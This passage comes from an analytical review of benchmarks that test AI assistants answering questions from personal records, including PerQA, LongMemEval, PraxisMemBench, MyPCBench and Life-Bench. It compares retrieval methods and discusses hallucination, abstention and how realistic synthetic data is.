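A summary also makes many claims, while a suggestion in an email may make only one. Suppose each summary contains ten claims and 12% of summaries have at least one that is unsupported. If errors are independent, the rate for a single claim is 1 − 0.88^(1/10), or about 1.3%. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* partly supports this reasoning, as it found that most hallucinations in legal answers were isolated claims in otherwise supported answers. The rate for "6,500 euros" could still be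 higher, because the model has to work out from the minutes what the group agreed on, while an average claim in a summary may be easier to copy.

Supplying relevant documents by hand doesn't guarantee a good answer. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders gave NotebookLM (now Gemini Notebook) a small set of relevant briefs, put 100 queries to it, and found problems in 66% of the outputs. The problems included hallucinations, wrong references to the briefs, missed legal nuances, omissions, and long-winded or irrelevant answers. The test gives no separate rate for hallucinations, and it can't show how much the briefs helped because the defenders didn't run the same queries without them. A user who writes to Ana would notice a long-winded suggestion at once, but would have to open the note to discover a wrong reference.

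## Evidence from personal records

Results on court opinions and service manuals may not carry over to personal notes, because people write those documents for strangers and notes for themselves. But few people would let researchers publish their mail, so most tests on personal records use invented people.

### Counting and combining

In *Recursive Question Understanding for Complex Question Answering over Heterogeneous Personal Data*, Christmann and Weikum (2025) present PerQA, a test with questions like "How often did I meet Ana this year?" Members of their research group filled in questionnaires about the families, jobs, hobbies and tastes of 20 invented people. A program then generated about 40,000 events for each person, with fields such as date, place and participants. A language model rewrote events like restaurant visits as calendar entries, mails or social media posts. The systems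 being tested receive these texts but not the original fields, which supply the correct answers to the 3,567 questions.

The final test used six of the people, with an average of 44,965 records each. About 85% were songs the person had played. Only 3,561 were calendar entries, emails or posts, which is close to the 3,000 notes in the running example.

Christmann and Weikum compared three methods. Their RAG system searched the records, reranked the results and gave the model the best 100. In the second method, the model translated the question into SQL, a language for querying databases. SQL can count exactly, but it can't interpret the text of an email. Their own system, ReQAP, breaks the question into steps. Small models find the relevant texts and extract fields from them, and ordinary code does the filtering, matching and counting. The table gives the percentages of correct answers. In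 the "within 10%" columns, numbers within 10% of the right answer also count as correct. The small model in the table has 1 billion parameters and was trained for the task.

| Method | GPT-4o, exact | GPT-4o, within 10% | Small model, exact | Small model, within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 14.9 | 20 | 2.9 | 6 |
| Generated SQL | 31.9 | 44 | 31.5 | 47 |
| ReQAP | 38.6 | 52 | 38.0 | 53 |

A companion paper, *The REQAP System for Question Answering over Personal Information* (Christmann and Weikum, 2025), traces the question "How often did I eat Italian food after a yoga workout?" A RAG system would retrieve the 100 records that best match it. The average person in the test has 822 tracked workouts, so many of the 100 could be workouts with no Italian meal afterwards. The model would have to compare all the dates while writing its answer. It would also have to match a calendar entry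 and a social media post that describe the same yoga session, or it might count that session twice.

ReQAP starts from the whole question and works towards simpler ones:

1. Count the times the user ate Italian food after a yoga workout.
2. To find these, match Italian meals with earlier yoga workouts by time.
3. To find the yoga workouts, take all workouts and keep those of the type "yoga".
4. Search for all workouts and all Italian meals.

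It then carries out the steps in reverse order. The search returns every record that seems to match, instead of a fixed number of records. It also merges records whose times overlap, so the two yoga records become one. A small model fills in missing fields, such as the type of workout in a post. The program finds one meal that followed a yoga session and answers "once". The user can open the restaurant entry and both yoga records to check the answer.

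Even ReQAP got most of the questions wrong, partly because missing a single record makes an exact count wrong. Christmann and Weikum examined 50 wrong answers and found that the steps themselves were wrong in half, the search failed in 28%, and field extraction failed in 22%.

Newer models would probably raise all these scores, but no model can identify someone's most-played song from 100 of 38,000 plays. RAG does better when questions need fewer records. On questions adapted from TimelineQA, an older test, and asked about the same six people, RAG with Llama 3.3 answered 36.9% correctly, compared with 28.6% for ReQAP. With GPT-4o, RAG answered 32.1% correctly and ReQAP 35.7%.

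### Twenty students and their own data

Christmann and Weikum also tested ReQAP on real records. Twenty undergraduates exported their data from services such as Apple, Netflix and Spotify and ran the system on their own laptops with the internet connection off. Each wrote about 100 questions and picked 20 that a perfect system could answer from the data. The students judged about 28% of the answers fully correct. The paper also reports 41% as "almost correct", which probably includes the 28%.

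The students then asked 20 slightly adjusted PerQA questions about the same data and judged 45% of the answers fully correct. Since the system and the data hadn't changed, the students' own questions seem to have been harder than the invented ones. Their wording or subject matter may have been less predictable. Structure wasn't the main difference, because 94% of the students' questions broke down into the same kinds of steps as some PerQA question.

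When one student asked for their most expensive purchase, ReQAP returned 730 euros, a figure from a mailing-list message offering an apartment for rent. The right purchase was among its top few results, but that one irrelevant message displaced it. An assistant could make the same mistake with Ana's budget if the venue's price list contained a larger figure.

Christmann and Weikum asked the students how certain they were about whether each answer was right and how well they understood the way ReQAP had reached it. The average ratings were 8.6 and 7.0 out of 10. The study didn't check whether the certainty was justified, and few people could confirm from memory a total such as how many kilometres they ran last year. It also didn't run RAG on the students' data, so it can't show whether ReQAP's advantage over RAG holds outside the invented records.

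### Facts from old conversations

PersonaBench and LongMemEval test whether a system can recover facts about a user from earlier conversations. In their test of personalised query expansion, Zhang and colleagues reported recall at 5, the share of needed passages that appear in the top five search results. Averaged over three small models, a plain embedding search had a recall of only 0.40 on PersonaBench's questions about basic information and 0.46 on the easier questions about preferences.

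LongMemEval has 500 questions and comes in two sizes. The histories in the smaller version have about 115,000 tokens and those in the larger one about 1.5 million, the same as the example collection. With one of the embedding models, the two versions compare as follows:

| | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| First result is relevant | 79% | 53% |
| Recall at 5 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

In the larger version, the best personalised method raised recall only to 0.55. The embedding models are small, and a hybrid search with a reranker would probably do better. Still, a collection of 1.5 million tokens is evidently large enough for a simple search to miss a lot.

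Supplying the right conversations removes most of the errors. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites results from LongMemEval's original paper, in which models received only the conversations containing the evidence. The best model answered 92.4% of questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 75.6%. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may make fewer such errors.

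### Knowing the user and knowing the procedure

Qin and colleagues also published their own test, PraxisMemBench, in October 2026. An assistant needs both personal memory (facts about the user) and procedural memory (how the user wants something done). In one task, a woman who works in player safety at a games company asks the assistant to move an order from her personal card to a suitable work account. Her job determines which account is right. An earlier instruction from her requires the assistant to first confirm that the order is still pending and look up her payment methods.

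The test has 20 invented users with 25 sessions each. Engineers and language models wrote each user's history in chronological order, so that jobs, households and preferences change over time. In 360 of the 500 sessions, the assistant has to act in simulated applications or write a document, and in the rest it answers questions about the user's past. The full histories average about 664,000 tokens. The model Qwen3.7-Plus carried out the tasks in every set-up, including the one that used the memory functions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

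A session with a task counts as successful if the assistant scores at least 75% on each kind of memory the task requires, even if it makes other mistakes. The last two columns cover only the questions about the user's past.

| Where the memories come from | Successful sessions | Needed facts included | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 14.4% | 37.7% | 57.1% |
| Embedding search | 16.0% | 34.9% | 50.5% |
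| Claude Code's memory | 20.6% | 35.2% | 54.8% |
| Recent history in the prompt | 27.4% | 43.4% | 57.1% |
| PraxisMem | 40.8% | 69.6% | 82.3% |
| The right memories, supplied directly | 86.2% | 98.5% | 99.3% |

The same model succeeded in 86.2% of sessions when it had the right memories, so most failures began with missing or badly organised ones. PraxisMem, the researchers' own system, keeps notes in files for the user's current situation, dated events and procedures. They trained the model that maintains these files on other invented users from the same test, which may give it an advantage that wouldn't carry over to real notes.

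The comparison between search and recent history is uneven because the search methods could add only 4,096 tokens of memories to the prompt, fewer than ten whole notes from the example collection, while the recent-history set-up allowed 128,000 tokens in total. Recent history also lost more accuracy on older memories. Its scores were 30.0 points lower for memories more than a week old than for newer ones, compared with a 17.9-point drop for embedding search.

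An assistant's stored conversations can outrank the memories it needs, as one failure shows. Morgan, one of the invented users, asked for a brief on three related emails. Morgan had been delegating first drafts to interns because of a wrist problem, and the third email explained when the interns could do the work. The program searched separate stores for personal and procedural memories. In the personal results, the decision to delegate ranked fifteenth, while the first nine results were near-duplicates that restated the request itself, down to the filename and headings.

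That record still reached the model, because the program kept up to 20 results from each store. But the model never opened the third email, and its brief didn't assign the work to the interns. With a limit of ten results, the model would have had even less information. An assistant that saves every request as a memory will keep finding old or repeated requests, because the closest match to a request is another copy of it. It should exclude saved requests from the search or at least remove the duplicates.

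Qin and colleagues also ran a version in which the assistant had to decide for itself when to search its memory, as an assistant that makes unprompted suggestions must. The more advanced memory systems searched in only 57.3% of sessions on average, and most methods completed fewer tasks.

### Desktops, photographs and a small graph

*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang et al., June 2026) tested whether agents can work with someone's records across a whole computer. Its 17 imitation web applications held about 42,000 records for one person, Michael Scott from the television series *The Office*. Six models attempted 184 tasks, such as working out what he usually tips on food deliveries. The models operated the desktop and could run commands, but had no personal index to search.

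The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fully completed 55.4% of the tasks. It completed 66% of those that involved one application and 36% of those that involved seven or more. It completed 82% of the 11 tasks that required inferring habits, but only 54% of the 13 that required looking up a single fact. Anthropic has since released stronger models. Michael Scott also doesn't represent a private person well, because a model can learn about his colleagues and habits from its training data.

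*Life-Bench* (Hu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs instead of documents. It has 11,811 questions about ten invented people, each with about 289 generated images. Four families of search methods, including keyword search, embeddings and graphs, averaged 58 to 78% accuracy on questions that only require recognising a person or pet. They averaged 30 to 57% on questions about a particular event, and every method stayed below 40% on questions that combine several events. No method was best throughout. As in PerQA, accuracy fell when answers depended on more records, so the problem isn't limited to text.

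A graph of linked facts, like the one in MemoProAgent, should make such combinations easier. *The EpisTwin* (Servedio, Aghilar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds such a graph from a user's notes, calendar, photos and other files. In a test with 100 questions about 71 invented items, model judges rated 87% of the system's answers positively.

This is weak evidence for graphs. The paper includes no comparison with another system, and the collection is so small that an assistant might be able to answer the questions by processing all of it. Of the 100 questions, 63 needed only one kind of source. One of the four judges, Qwen3-32B, also runs the system's agents, and it gave more positive ratings than any of the other three.

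### Accuracy is not abstention

These tests say much more about whether an assistant can find an answer than about whether it makes one up.

| Test | Questions or tasks | What the reported scores measure |
|---|---|---|
| PerQA | 3,567 | Correct answers |
| Students' own data | 400 | Correct answers, as judged by the students |
| PersonaBench | About 300 | Needed passages found |
| LongMemEval | 500 | Needed passages found, and correct answers |
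| PraxisMemBench | 500 | Use of memories, and claims that the right answer supports |
| MyPCBench | 184 | Completed tasks, with invented details counted among the failures |
| Life-Bench | 11,811 | Correct answers |
| EpisTwin's test | 100 | Quality of answers, as judged by models |

PraxisMemBench comes closest to measuring hallucination. When the assistant used embedding search, about half of the claims in its answers about the user's past had no support in the correct answer. Some of these claims could be outdated facts copied from a real memory, so the rate of invented claims is probably lower.

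Jang and colleagues sorted the judge's explanations for failed requirements into five groups, and only 31 of 884 concerned invented personal details. Stopping too early and skipping a required application were far more common. The figure doesn't measure how often answers contain invented details, because the judge checked only the requirements on its list.

None of the reported scores measures how often an assistant declines when the records don't contain the answer. Several tests deliberately exclude such cases. Christmann and Weikum removed questions with an empty answer or a count of zero, which they considered unnatural, and the students picked only answerable questions. Hu and colleagues kept only questions with explicit support, and Jang and colleagues confirmed that each expected answer was available on the desktop.

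Real users ask about things they never wrote down, and an unprompted suggestion can easily concern something that isn't in the notes either. The test of video reminders did include such cases, and ordinary retrieval did badly on them. Adding questions to PerQA about unrecorded deadlines and meetings that never happened would be more useful for judging an assistant than adding another thousand answerable questions.

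### Invented lives and real notes

Some of the evidence comes from real people, including the students' data, the partly synthetic logs in JARVIS-Bench, the records behind the synthetic memoir and the small trial of REMORA. The public defenders who tested NotebookLM used real legal briefs, which are far more carefully written than most private notes.

The invented records are probably too tidy. In PerQA, a language model starts from an event with all its fields filled in and writes a mail about it in complete sentences. People checked 100 of these events and found that the texts matched the meaning of the original fields in every case. A real note about the workshop might be "Lisbon thing, 6.5 ok w/ A". It leaves out the word "budget" and shortens the name and the amount, though it would have been clear to the user in June. A keyword search for "workshop budget" would miss it, an embedding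 might not help much, and a model that received it could not reliably interpret "6.5".

Real notes also contradict each other by accident and stop halfway through a thought. Minutes from June may contradict a figure from March without mentioning it. Invented histories usually explain such changes. PraxisMemBench, for example, required a plausible event for every change in a user's life. Scores on synthetic records are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for assistants that work mainly from hasty notes.

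The students' results, however, suggest that real data aren't harder than invented data, at least for lists of songs and films from Spotify and Netflix. Small versions of ReQAP scored between 19 and 30% on questions about invented people, while the comparable version the students used scored 45% on similar questions about their own data. The students may have judged the answers generously, and such lists are much tidier than notes.

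Test designers can also make invented records harder than real ones. PraxisMemBench deliberately omits needed details from its requests and adds plausible wrong options. Of its 360 practical tasks, 84% require both kinds of memory. Most emails to Ana would need neither a procedure nor a fact from nine months ago. The benchmark's 16% success rate for embedding search is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary suggestion would be right.

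Hu and colleagues compared the captions of their images with those from real photo accounts to gauge how realistic their data are. The average distance between captions within an account was 0.91 for invented people and 0.96 for real ones, so the invented lives were slightly less varied. However, some similarity was inevitable because they had based the invented events on captions of real photographs from the same collection. The comparison also doesn't test for private abbreviations, because a model wrote both sets of captions.

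The best argument for synthetic records is that researchers know the right answers. PerQA's hidden fields give the exact number of Italian meals after yoga, which a real person would have to reconstruct from the same incomplete records as the assistant. In Morgan's case, the researchers could trace the failure to a particular result because they had written the history. Synthetic records also protect privacy. Christmann and Weikum point out that co-workers might recognise a user even in anonymised data.

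Because their answers are known, synthetic records are well suited to comparing methods, as long as rough notes would affect all the methods equally. But shorthand, for example, might hurt keyword search more than it hurts an agent that tries several spellings. Researchers could test this without using anyone's private mail by having people rewrite PerQA's texts as hurried notes, keeping the hidden fields as the answer key, and rerunning the same systems.
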